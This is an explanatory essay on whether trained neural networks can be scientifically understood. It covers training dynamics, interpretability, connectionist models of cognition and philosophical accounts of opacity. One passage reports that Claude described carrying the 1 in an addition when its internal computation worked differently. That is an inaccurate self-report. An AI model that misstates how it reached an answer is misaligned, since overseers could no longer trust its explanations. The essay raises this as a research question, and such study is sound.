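# Can deep learning be scientifically understood, and what would a science of artificial minds look like?

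## What a trained network is and what there is to explain

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer learns a task from examples by adjusting an artificial neural network, usually one with many layers. Chatbots, image generators and most translation software work this way. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes that stand for words, and turns them into other numbers through a long series of simple operations. The output depends on adjustable numbers inside the network, called weights. Engineers write a program that searches for good weights rather than choosing the weights themselves, and they often cannot explain how the resulting network works.

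Researchers disagree about whether there can be a science of such systems. Some look for mathematical laws of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect these laws to add up to a physics-like theory that they call learning mechanics. Others study the internals of trained networks to find out what they compute. Still others draw on psychology to ask what kind of mind, if any, these networks have. The disagreement is partly about the word "understand", which can mean several different things.

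### The parts of a network

A network's architecture is the fixed set of operations it performs and their order. The operations are usually arranged in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The architecture doesn't define a specific computation until its weights are set. A trained network is an architecture together with the weights produced by one training run.

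Training needs a way to keep score. The loss is a number that measures the network's error on data, and training tries to reduce it. The standard method is gradient descent, which starts from weights drawn at random and repeats one update:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting it moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose rather than one the network learns. Another hyperparameter is the width of a layer, which is how many numbers the layer produces. The ultimate goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on data not used in training.

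### A network with two weights

Almost everything that makes trained networks puzzling already has a small counterpart in this one:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

The first layer multiplies the input by w₁ and the second multiplies the result by w₂. There is no nonlinear function. The training data is a single example, x = 1 with target 2, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w₂w₁ − 2)².

Both weights, w₁ and w₂, start at 1, so the output is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The slope of the loss for w₁ is (w₂w₁ − 2) · w₂, which is −1, and by symmetry so is the slope for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts 0.1 × (−1) from each weight, so both become 1.1. The output is then 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the loss falls to about 0.31. After ten steps the output is 1.98.

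If the same program starts from w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, the output is again 1, so before training this network computes the same function as the first. But the slopes are different, at −0.5 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. One step gives weights of 2.05 and 0.7 and an output of 1.435, which is much closer to the target than the first run was after one step.

Where do the two runs end? For very small steps there is an exact answer, because w₁² − w₂² never changes during training. Both squares change at the same rate, −2(w₂w₁ − 2) · w₁w₂, so their difference stays put. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, use this conserved quantity to predict the end from the start. Call it h. If both weights start positive and training converges on a product of 2, then

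w₁ = √( (h + √(h² + 16)) / 2 ) and w₂ = 2 / w₁

From (1, 1), h is 0 and both weights end at √2, about 1.41. From (2, 0.5), h is 3.75 and the weights end at about 2.15 and 0.93. (At a learning rate of 0.1 the law holds only roughly: the first step from (2, 0.5) already takes h from 3.75 to 3.71.)

Either way the product is 2, so either network doubles any number put into it, as would any other pair of weights with product 2. This pattern holds for deep linear networks in general, which have many layers and no nonlinear functions. Wendin and Altafini (2025) explain in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that a squared-error loss has infinitely many lowest points in these networks, and that the starting weights decide which one training reaches. The exact prediction of the end point soon fails as networks grow. Nguyen and Montúfar find that when a two-by-two grid of weights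 replaces each single weight, the conserved quantities only narrow the end point down to a one-dimensional family.

The two networks also illustrate generalisation. The single training example doesn't specify the output for x = 3, but both networks give 6, because their architecture can only produce a straight line through zero, w₂ · w₁ · x, and the training example fixes its slope. Whether 6 is correct depends on the process that produced the training example.

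A person wrote the formula, the loss, the learning rate and the starting weights, but training produced the final weights, 2.15 and 0.93. With two weights this hardly matters, because anyone can multiply them and see what the network does.

### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives a compact account of how one works. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts to encode what the token might mean. Modern LLMs use an architecture called the transformer, introduced in 2017, whose main operation is attention. Attention mixes information from earlier positions into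 the vector at each position, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of following instructions and on human ratings of its answers.

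The program that does the first, larger part of this can be very short. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains and runs a complete GPT-type language model in a single Python file of about 200 lines. It learns from a list of names and then prints invented ones. The file fixes an architecture with one layer and 16 numbers per token, which gives 4,192 weights. The program draws these at random from a bell curve around zero and adjusts them a thousand times, using a refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of the slopes. The file contains the training procedure but not the trained weights, so someone can understand every line and still not know what the 700th weight will be after training or what it contributes to a plausible name.

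Modern systems scale this up to hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the result to gardening. One can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?" Engineers have better access to their networks than gardeners have to their plants. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, slope and loss value at every step. They conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, though that depends on what one means by opacity.

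### Four things a theory might explain

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 36 + 59 and it answers 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined this sum inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The example is useful because there are four quite different answers to why the chatbot said 95.

One answer is about why training succeeds. The model learned to add from text, without being given a procedure, using a loss that rewards good guesses about the next token. A theory of training would explain why gradient descent on that loss arrives at weights that add correctly, presumably also for sums that never appeared in the text. It would be based on the loss, the data and the starting weights, without needing to refer to 36 or 59, and would apply to a great many networks.

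A theory might instead explain why some design choice helps. Before transformers, the usual networks for text were recurrent ones, which read a passage in order and compress what they have read into a list of numbers of fixed length. Keller and Eisenmann describe how this loses information over long stretches, whereas attention gives direct access to any earlier token. In the sum, the position where the answer begins can therefore use both of the numbers being added at once. This comparison of two architectures doesn't explain how a given transformer adds.

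How this particular network adds is a question about what it computes. Anthropic found two paths running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly, which together produce 95. It found neither a memorised table of sums nor the schoolbook method with carrying. This finding applies to one set of weights, and another training run may end at different weights, as the two-weight network shows. The finding is also incomplete, since Anthropic estimates that its method of analysis captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

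The last thing to explain is cognition, meaning whether the system thinks at all and, if so, how. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, but that is not what the researchers saw inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints. It is unclear whether Claude's answer was a mistaken report of its own reasoning or not a report at all, and whether the model knows how to add. The two paths are evidence on these questions but don't settle them, because the answers also depend on what knowing and reporting require.

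Kelly argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that saying an LLM only predicts the next token, or only matches patterns, describes the pressure that training puts on a system and leaves out the system that results. That seems right. In the sum example, "it predicts the next token" is true both of a network with a memorised table and of one with two parallel paths. The phrase therefore doesn't show that an LLM cannot think, as people often claim, but rejecting that claim doesn't show that it does think. We have an exact theory of the two-weight network's training and a complete description of what it computes, and nobody would say that it thinks.

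### Marr's levels

The most common way of sorting explanations in this field comes from the study of vision. The neuroscientist David Marr had become disappointed with recordings from single brain cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) imagined someone finding a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. This would show that such a cell exists, but not why it exists or how to build one. Marr proposed that an information-processing machine needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

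The computational level covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, two piles paid for separately cost the same as one, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition. That is a little too strong, since a register that kept only the last digit, so that 6 + 9 gave 5, would also obey all four. (One of the two paths in Claude does something like this.) But Marr is still right that the reasons for adding come from shopping, not from the wiring.

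The level of representation and algorithm describes how the machine carries out its task. A cash register might store prices as ordinary decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum passes 9, or it might use binary numerals and a different procedure. The implementation level describes the physical device. A register full of transistors and a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm, and Marr mentions a machine made of wooden Tinkertoys that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

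The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to work out the others. Marr thought the top level mattered most. He compared studying perception only through neurons to studying bird flight only through feathers, which make no sense without aerodynamics.

It is not obvious how to apply Marr's levels to neural networks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) puts the training objective at the computational level and the weights and units at the implementation level, with the algorithm in between still to be discovered. Keller and Eisenmann begin by placing the levels differently: the hardware is ordinary chips, the algorithm is a known series of matrix multiplications, and the problem is whatever the loss specifies. On that reading, people already know all three levels, yet LLMs keep doing things that nobody predicted.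 *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that the difficulty arises because the levels can apply either to the learning process or to the network it produces. Saying that the finished network multiplies matrices is correct but trivial, because that is how it answers every question. Marr's algorithmic level calls for something more specific, such as combining the rough estimate with the exact last digit.

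### Mechanistic, functional and mathematical explanations

A mechanistic explanation names the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Researchers can test it by altering the parts. Anthropic found that when Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state where Dallas is, an internal step represents Texas. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, favour explanations of this kind because they think explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole.

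Functional explanations start from what a system is for, or what shaped it, and don't require looking inside it. LLMs learn to predict text, so we might expect them to do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency shouldn't matter. Ku and colleagues report a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, which appears less often in text. The explanation predicts these errors well but doesn't show how the model counts.

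Mathematical explanations derive a result from stated assumptions, as when we used the conserved quantity to explain the weights 2.15 and 0.93. They can be exact, and they hold as far as the assumptions do. Nguyen and Montúfar derived similar conserved quantities for attention, again assuming very small steps, then checked them in a six-layer language model trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 ordinary updates. Most of the quantities drifted less than comparison quantities that are not conserved under the theory. For some weights in two layers, this was true only for the first 5,000 updates.

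## Trained networks as theories of the mind, from 1986

In the 1980s, a number of psychologists hoped that trained networks could help explain the human mind. Their approach, connectionism, models mental processes with networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists aimed to replace formal rules and sentence-like representations in theories of the mind.

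### A past tense without rules

Children learning English start with the past tenses of a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and get them right ("came", "went"). Later they start saying "comed" and "goed", and they add "-ed" to verbs that an experimenter has made up. Over several years the correct irregular forms return. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that the child has discovered a rule. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that goes through much the same sequence although nobody wrote a rule into it. They compared it to a honeycomb, which gets its regular shape from balls of wax pressing on one another and contains no statement of the pattern.

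The network has 460 input units, which encode the sound of a verb's root, and 460 output units, which encode the sound of its past tense. Each unit stands for a combination of sound features in neighbouring positions. A weight connects every input to every output. An output unit adds up the weights from the inputs that are on, and switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sum − θ)/T))

where θ is the unit's own threshold and T sets how random it is. If a unit stays off when it should be on, training raises each weight from an active input by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If it comes on wrongly, training does the reverse.

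A toy version with eight inputs and eight outputs shows where the childlike errors come from. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8, which gives 18 possible patterns. The regular output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Rumelhart and McClelland made 1-4-7 the only exception, with an output identical to its input. They first trained the network on this exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, until each output unit was right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. Seventeen patterns now shifted the weights towards swapping and only one shifted them the other way, so after ten rounds the network swapped the exception too. As the regular patterns produced fewer errors, they also caused fewer changes to the weights, which allowed the network to slowly relearn the exception.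 After 500 rounds it nearly always got the exception right.

The full network did the same with real verbs. It began with ten common ones, eight of them irregular, and after ten passes Rumelhart and McClelland added 410 more, 334 of them regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once, and forms like "gived" scored higher than the correct ones until about the thirtieth pass. After 200 passes, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. On 86 verbs outside its training set, it got over 90% of the sound features right, and nearly 85% for the irregular ones. When it had to produce whole words, it gave both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". It also gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", an error that children are unlikely to make.

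The timing of the errors is less impressive than it looks, because performance fell exactly when the modellers added the 410 verbs. They pointed out that children's vocabularies also grow explosively at some stage, but admitted that their schedule exaggerated the jump. The model shows that a learner can produce "goed" without having a rule, but it is weaker evidence that children produce it for the same reason as the network.

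### What NETtalk's hidden units encoded

The past-tense network had no layers between input and output. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network with one such layer, called NETtalk. It takes in a window of seven letters and is trained to give the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units for the letters and 26 output units, most of which describe how the mouth makes the sound. Between them are 80 hidden units, so called because the training data doesn't specify what they should do. Counting the thresholds, the network has 18,629 weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg set them by backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the error for every weight by working backwards from the output.

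Early in training, NETtalk produced babble, with one vowel sound for every vowel and one consonant sound for every consonant. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a first-grader's conversation, it got 95% of the sounds right, and it got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the thousand most common English words. It then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words without further training, and 90% after five passes through the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the standard network hold about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary takes up nearly two million, so the network could not have memorised all those words.

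One of the network's hidden units responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, so examining them one by one revealed little. Sejnowski and Rosenberg turned to the pattern across all 80. They listed the 79 pairings of a letter with a sound in the training words, such as "c" pronounced as k. For each pairing, they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave a point in 80-dimensional space. A clustering program then joined nearby points into groups, and those groups into larger ones, to form a tree. The highest branch separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, whereas consonants grouped more by how similar they sounded.

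They repeated this for three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. This is an early finding about what a network computes that held across training runs, though part of the agreement may come from the output code, which all three networks shared and which already describes vowels and consonants largely by different features. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not offer NETtalk as a model of how children learn to read. They noted that children learn to talk before they learn to read, while NETtalk does in one stage what children do in two.

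### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks of this kind could not be the right theory of thought, however well they performed. They defended what they called the classical view, that thoughts are built from symbols much as sentences are built from words, and that thinking operates on this structure. Their main evidence was that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The classical view explains this, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same grammar.

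A network, by contrast, can learn from suitable training examples to represent that John loves Mary and still be unable to represent that Mary loves John. Other examples might well produce a systematic network, but its systematicity would then be an accident of training, and in people it doesn't look like an accident. The connectionist could respond by designing the network so that its states do have parts and a grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network merely implements a classical mind. We would learn from it about the machinery that thought runs on, at the lowest of Marr's levels, but the classical theory of psychology would not change.

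Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist theorist, tried to escape between the two. Smolensky's networks do represent structure, but by blending patterns of activity instead of stringing symbols together. Here is a small example of the method, known as tensor products. Let John be the pattern (1, 2) and Mary the pattern (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). To put someone in a role, multiply their pattern by each number of the role in turn, and then add the results for the two people:

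John loves Mary = (1, 2, 1, 2) + (3, 1, −3, −1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

Mary loves John = (3, 1, 3, 1) + (1, 2, −1, −2) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

No number in either total stands for John or Mary alone, since each mixes the two. Yet adding the first and second pairs and halving the result recovers the lover, which is (1, 2) in the first case and (3, 1) in the second. Smolensky held that such a system can follow symbolic rules approximately, while the exact laws of its behaviour are numerical. The classical theory would then approximate the network's behaviour somewhat as Newton's physics approximates quantum mechanics, and the network would be more than an implementation of that theory.

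Fodor's side replied that a part we can only recover by calculation is not there to cause anything, and that nothing yet requires the network to be systematic. The second point seems stronger. The method gives us both thoughts about John and Mary only because we decided that anyone could fill either role.

Chater and Oaksford objected to dismissing networks as "merely" implementation. Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that psychology is autonomous, so the details of implementation don't matter to it. But networks share attractive properties with people. NETtalk's performance, for example, declined only gradually as its makers damaged its weights. Chater and Oaksford argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn have to appeal to implementation to explain these properties, which means giving up the assumption of autonomy.

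### McCloskey's objection

The next dispute was about a successful model of reading aloud. English spelling has exceptions such as "yacht", whose pronunciation a reader has to know, but people can also read aloud made-up words such as "slint". Many psychologists concluded that the mind has two routes from print to sound, a store of known words and a set of spelling rules. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland presented a network with one hidden layer that reproduced many findings about human readers without a word store or spelling rules.

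Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) denied that such a network is a theory of reading. It argued that a theory must state what people have stored, in what form, and how they use it to get from print to sound. A network's knowledge of spelling is in its weights, which its builders did not choose. Even if the network matches human readers on every test, down to their mistakes, its builders may be unable to state how it reads. They would then not be proposing a theory by presenting the network, any more than they would by introducing someone who reads well.

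A simulation of a theory starts from a theory that somebody already holds, and its author can tell which parts of the program express the theory and which are there for convenience. The builders of a trained network often cannot tell which of its features were responsible for the match. McCloskey concluded that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they can help people develop theories.

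Coltheart pointed out in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* that when David Plaut and McClelland built an improved reading network, they had to test it to find out whether it used one route or two. They had designed its layers and connections, but they didn't know its functional architecture, meaning how it divided up the work, which is the part psychologists care about. Coltheart also doubted that training would arrive at the human solution, even if people could recognise it. The random starting weights may decide which of several solutions a network reaches, as they did for the two-weight network earlier, and so may the number of hidden units. The improved network had 100 hidden units and about 700 exception words to learn, so it could not have given each exception its own unit, even if people do. NETtalk's three matching trees somewhat ease the worry about starting weights,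 but they don't help with the choice of architecture.

Christopher Green's *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (2001) illustrates the objection with a historian who trains a network on the social and economic conditions before many past uprisings until it gives the correct outcome for each one. The network "predicts" the French Revolution. Nothing inside it corresponds to anything in history or politics, so Green asks whether anyone has learned why revolutions happen.

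### Networks as laboratory animals

McCloskey's alternative was to treat networks somewhat like animal models. Researchers can control what a rat learns, damage parts of its brain, and work out a theory of how its memory works, which they can then test on people. The rat helps them develop a theory of human memory but is not itself one. Networks are even more convenient to study, because researchers can record everything that happens inside them and repeat their training from the start with one thing changed.

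Some connectionists were already working this way. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, describes a study by Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people confuse both words that look alike and words with related meanings. An earlier network had made both kinds of error after it was damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied the task definition, the architecture and the training procedure, and found that these hardly affected the error pattern. The pattern seemed to depend instead on a property that all the versions shared. Each had learned stable patterns of activity for word meanings, and nearby patterns settled into these. This suggests a hypothesis about how reading might work that researchers can test on patients.

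Seidenberg replied to McCloskey in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of theory. A descriptive theory summarises experimental results and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory, in a phrase Goldsmith quotes, appeals to "a small set of concepts that are independently motivated". Seidenberg thought connectionism supplied those concepts, and that combining them with the facts of English spelling and sound produced a theory of reading. Some of the theory's claims came before any modelling, such as that one mechanism handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words. Others emerged from the model, including a link between how common a word is and how much an unusual spelling slows the reader down. In *A Connectionist Modeling Approach to Word Recognition and Dyslexia*, from the same year, Seidenberg still described the goal as a theory "realized as a connectionist simulation model".

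Goldsmith puts the defence more bluntly, writing, "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models." That is right, but it grants McCloskey's main point. It is still disputed whether general principles explain reading when nobody can trace how a particular network applies them. The principles are also hard to refute. The 1989 network had trouble with made-up words, which might have counted against the single mechanism. In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) attributed the trouble to how the network encoded letters and sounds, and designed better codes. They may well have been right, but a theory that allows such repairs needs some other result that would count against it.

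### Centaur

The argument resumed in 2025 over a much larger network, Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* as a model that predicts human behaviour in almost any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They started from Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 experiments on decision-making, memory, learning and other topics. They turned each participant's whole session into text, up to about 32,000 tokens long, so that the model could learn to predict each choice from everything before it. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

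Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialised models psychologists had built for individual tasks, with very few exceptions. It also predicted choices well when the tasks had new cover stories or were altered. After fine-tuning, its internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely. Binz and colleagues saw this as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

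Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that the results support much less. They take up a charge that other critics made in 2025, the "ascription fallacy" of crediting a machine that produces human-like output with the mechanism that produces it in people. Centaur was trained to agree with human choices, so its agreement is to be expected, and many different mechanisms could produce it. A match with brain activity may arise just because the model and the person are dealing with the same task.

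Da Pelo and colleagues supported this with an experiment on the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, and the second choice may bring a reward. Psychologists use the task to tell whether people plan ahead or repeat what was rewarded before. The researchers took language models without Centaur's training and gave them only a description of how the task works. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training could also closely match brain scans.

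This shows that a good fit on this task can't settle whether Centaur works the way people do. It doesn't rule that out, since the rival models are language models too and might share some mechanism with us. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses a similar case. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether one can keep track of another person's false belief, but small changes to the stories made language models do much worse. A child who passes the original test can presumably handle the changed one, and we rely on that when we draw conclusions from the test.

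Centaur's defenders can point to its breadth. A specialised model only has to fit one experiment, and its author can adjust it until it does. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, agree that when a model fits a wide range of related findings, chance and flexible analysis are less likely to explain the fit, and they name Centaur as an example. But they warn that a model can have an excellent average fit and still fail on the comparison a study was designed to test.

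A better answer to the charge that prediction is not explanation is that Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing how several experts had rated them. A language model proposed a simple strategy that people might be using. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not, and used them to work out a better strategy. The new strategy fitted the data about as well as Centaur, and it explains the choices in a form short enough for anyone to read.

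### What would count as an explanation of people

Some researchers think that predicting well is enough to make a language model a good theory. Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything argued in 2024 that language models are better theories of certain judgements about grammar than linguists' theories are, because they predict those judgements better (cited in Suzuki and Sugawara 2026, *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*). On this view, language may be too complicated for any theory that people can understand, and wanting one is a prejudice. Opponents compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well by adding circles upon circles but did not explain why the planets move. They add that the models learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears.

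Suzuki and Sugawara think both camps treat explanation as all or nothing. A model can show how something could happen without showing how it actually does. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which counters on a grid move until about a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid resembles no real city, but the counters end up segregated, so strong prejudice is not necessary for segregation. Language models can similarly count against claims that something is impossible, such as the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples without inborn knowledge of it. The past-tense network is a good example of a model that shows how something could happen.

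A network would have to meet two further conditions to show how people actually do the task. It must take in the same kind of input as people and broadly predict what they do, and its internal workings must correspond to those of the brain at some suitable level of abstraction. Suzuki and Sugawara judge that current language models fall short. Goldsmith would reject the second condition, because connectionist explanations concern the algorithm and not the brain tissue that runs it. Coltheart wanted the psychologist to first work out a theory of how people do the task and then wire it into a network by hand, with no training.

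Shah and colleagues emphasize comparing networks, because one network that behaves like people shows only that such a network is possible. If researchers vary the architecture, training data or size and find that the human pattern disappears without one ingredient, they have reason to think that ingredient matters. Plaut and Shallice made this kind of comparison in their work on deep dyslexia, but doing so with a model of Centaur's size would take a lot of computation.

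Da Pelo and colleagues want similarity of mechanism as well as behaviour, but they don't ask for a copy of the brain. They cite Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's 1945 remark that the best model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". A useful model has to leave things out, so they grade systems by how closely their structure, generality and performance resemble ours. To grade Centaur's structure confidently, one would have to know what its weights compute, knowledge that McCloskey found missing for networks with a few hundred units.

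## What makes a trained network opaque, from 2004

The trouble McCloskey saw in trained networks also affects programs people write by hand. Scientists choose the equations for a climate simulation and write its code, but they may still be unable to say why it predicts a drought. In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys described such simulations as epistemically opaque, and in 2009 he defined the term. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, meaning the parts and steps that matter for judging its results. Humphreys was thinking of processes so fast and complex that nobody can in practice reproduce or understand them.

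The definition concerns what someone knows, so full access to the code doesn't remove opacity. Karpathy's microgpt, the 200-line program that learns from a list of names and invents new ones, is a good test case because nothing about it is secret. After a run, anyone can print its 4,192 weights and every multiplication that led to an invented name. The printout is enough to check the computer's arithmetic, but someone who wants to know why the network put an "a" after a "k" will find only several thousand numbers. Whether microgpt is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys's definition doesn't specify them.

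Humphreys recommended that where people cannot remove opacity, they stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel called this premature, partly because transparency helps scientists catch errors. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider were considering neural networks to help choose which particle collisions to keep. The detector registers 600 million collisions a second, of which the physicists save about 100, so if a network discards the interesting ones for a bad reason, they may never find out. Creel also denied that speed makes a computation opaque. A computer does even a simple sum too fast for anyone to follow, but people can examine the steps afterwards.

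### What the later definitions add

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms that affect people's lives, such as those for credit scoring. The first is that companies and states keep algorithms secret, and the second is that many people lack the technical skill to read them. The third, which affects even experts with full access, is that machine learning adjusts a great many numbers at once to optimise a result, whereas people reason on a smaller scale and in terms of what things mean. Making an algorithm public therefore doesn't make it fully understandable. Karpathy published the code for microgpt, and a programming course would teach someone to read it, but that person still wouldn't know what the 4,192 weights are doing.

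Creel divides this last kind of opacity by what the expert doesn't know. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. Someone can have one without the others. For example, a programmer may know that a program sorts a list by a standard method but not understand how its code does so.

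A machine learning system contains two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned, and Creel applies functional transparency to both. We know microgpt's learning algorithm and how the code carries it out, and if we store the random starting weights and the order of the names, we can repeat the run exactly. But we don't know what procedure for inventing names it has learned, or how the weights carry that procedure out. So people who call microgpt transparent and people who call it opaque may both be right, if they have different algorithms in mind.

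In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge made a similar distinction between two dimensions of opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what it has learned. Reducing one need not reduce the other. For example, we would learn a lot from a full log of microgpt's training about how its weights changed, but not how the finished weights relate to names.

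Boge thought what-opacity was peculiar to deep learning, because of how its models get their meaning. Physicists use one equation for many things that oscillate and gradually settle. Its variable may stand for the position of a mass on a spring or the concentration of a chemical, but in each use the physicist can say what the terms mean. In a neural network, people give a meaning only to the inputs and outputs. Microgpt's inputs stand for letters and its outputs for the probabilities of the next letter, but nobody assigned a meaning to its 700th weight.

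One objection is that a part may have a meaning that nobody gave it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found a unit in NETtalk that responded only to vowels, though they had not designed it to. Boge answered that models are tools people use to represent things, so a model "inside" a network is only a metaphor until someone interprets it. This answer seems to be mostly about the word "model". If researchers can discover what a unit responds to and confirm it by experiment, they have reduced what-opacity, whether or not the unit had a meaning beforehand.

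Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asked which properties of networks cause the opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its weights. Søgaard considered five properties that writers had blamed:

- size, meaning a very large number of weights
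- continuity, the use of continuous values instead of discrete symbols
- nonlinearity
- instrumentality, the use of internal variables with no assigned meaning
- incrementality, or learning from small batches of data in some order

The test is to add one property to a model that everyone finds transparent and see whether the model becomes opaque. Søgaard used small decision trees, which are nested if-then rules, and small naive Bayes classifiers, which use counts of how often each feature occurs with each label. Decision trees are already nonlinear, and so is a tax system with a threshold, which most people can follow. Naive Bayes classifiers already use continuous probabilities. A physicist who calculates momentum from mass is using a variable that combines volume and density, and this instrumentality doesn't make the calculation opaque.

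Søgaard concluded that size is enough for inference-opacity but not for training-opacity. A reader can follow the reasons when a naive Bayes classifier judges a short film review on four positive words and two negative ones, but not when there are thousands of words on each side. Yet each probability in even a huge naive Bayes classifier comes from a count that anyone can repeat. Incrementality can cause training-opacity but not inference-opacity. When a network learns from examples in sequence, changing their order may change its final weights, so even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody stored the order. The exception is an algorithm guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

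The two-weight network that we trained earlier passes on both counts, since it is tiny and had only one training example. Microgpt probably fails on both. Søgaard's further claim that a network's training is inaccessible only as long as its training history is missing is hard to accept. A complete history of microgpt's training would contain a thousand changes to each of 4,192 weights, or about 4.2 million numbers, and someone who had them all still wouldn't understand how it learned to produce plausible names. Size therefore seems to matter for training too. Søgaard's test shows which properties cause opacity by themselves, and he admitted he had no proof that size is the only such cause of inference-opacity. The test also can't rule out that properties which are harmless separately cause opacity together, though he pointed to other large, incremental learning methods that people regard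 as transparent.

### Grown and not built

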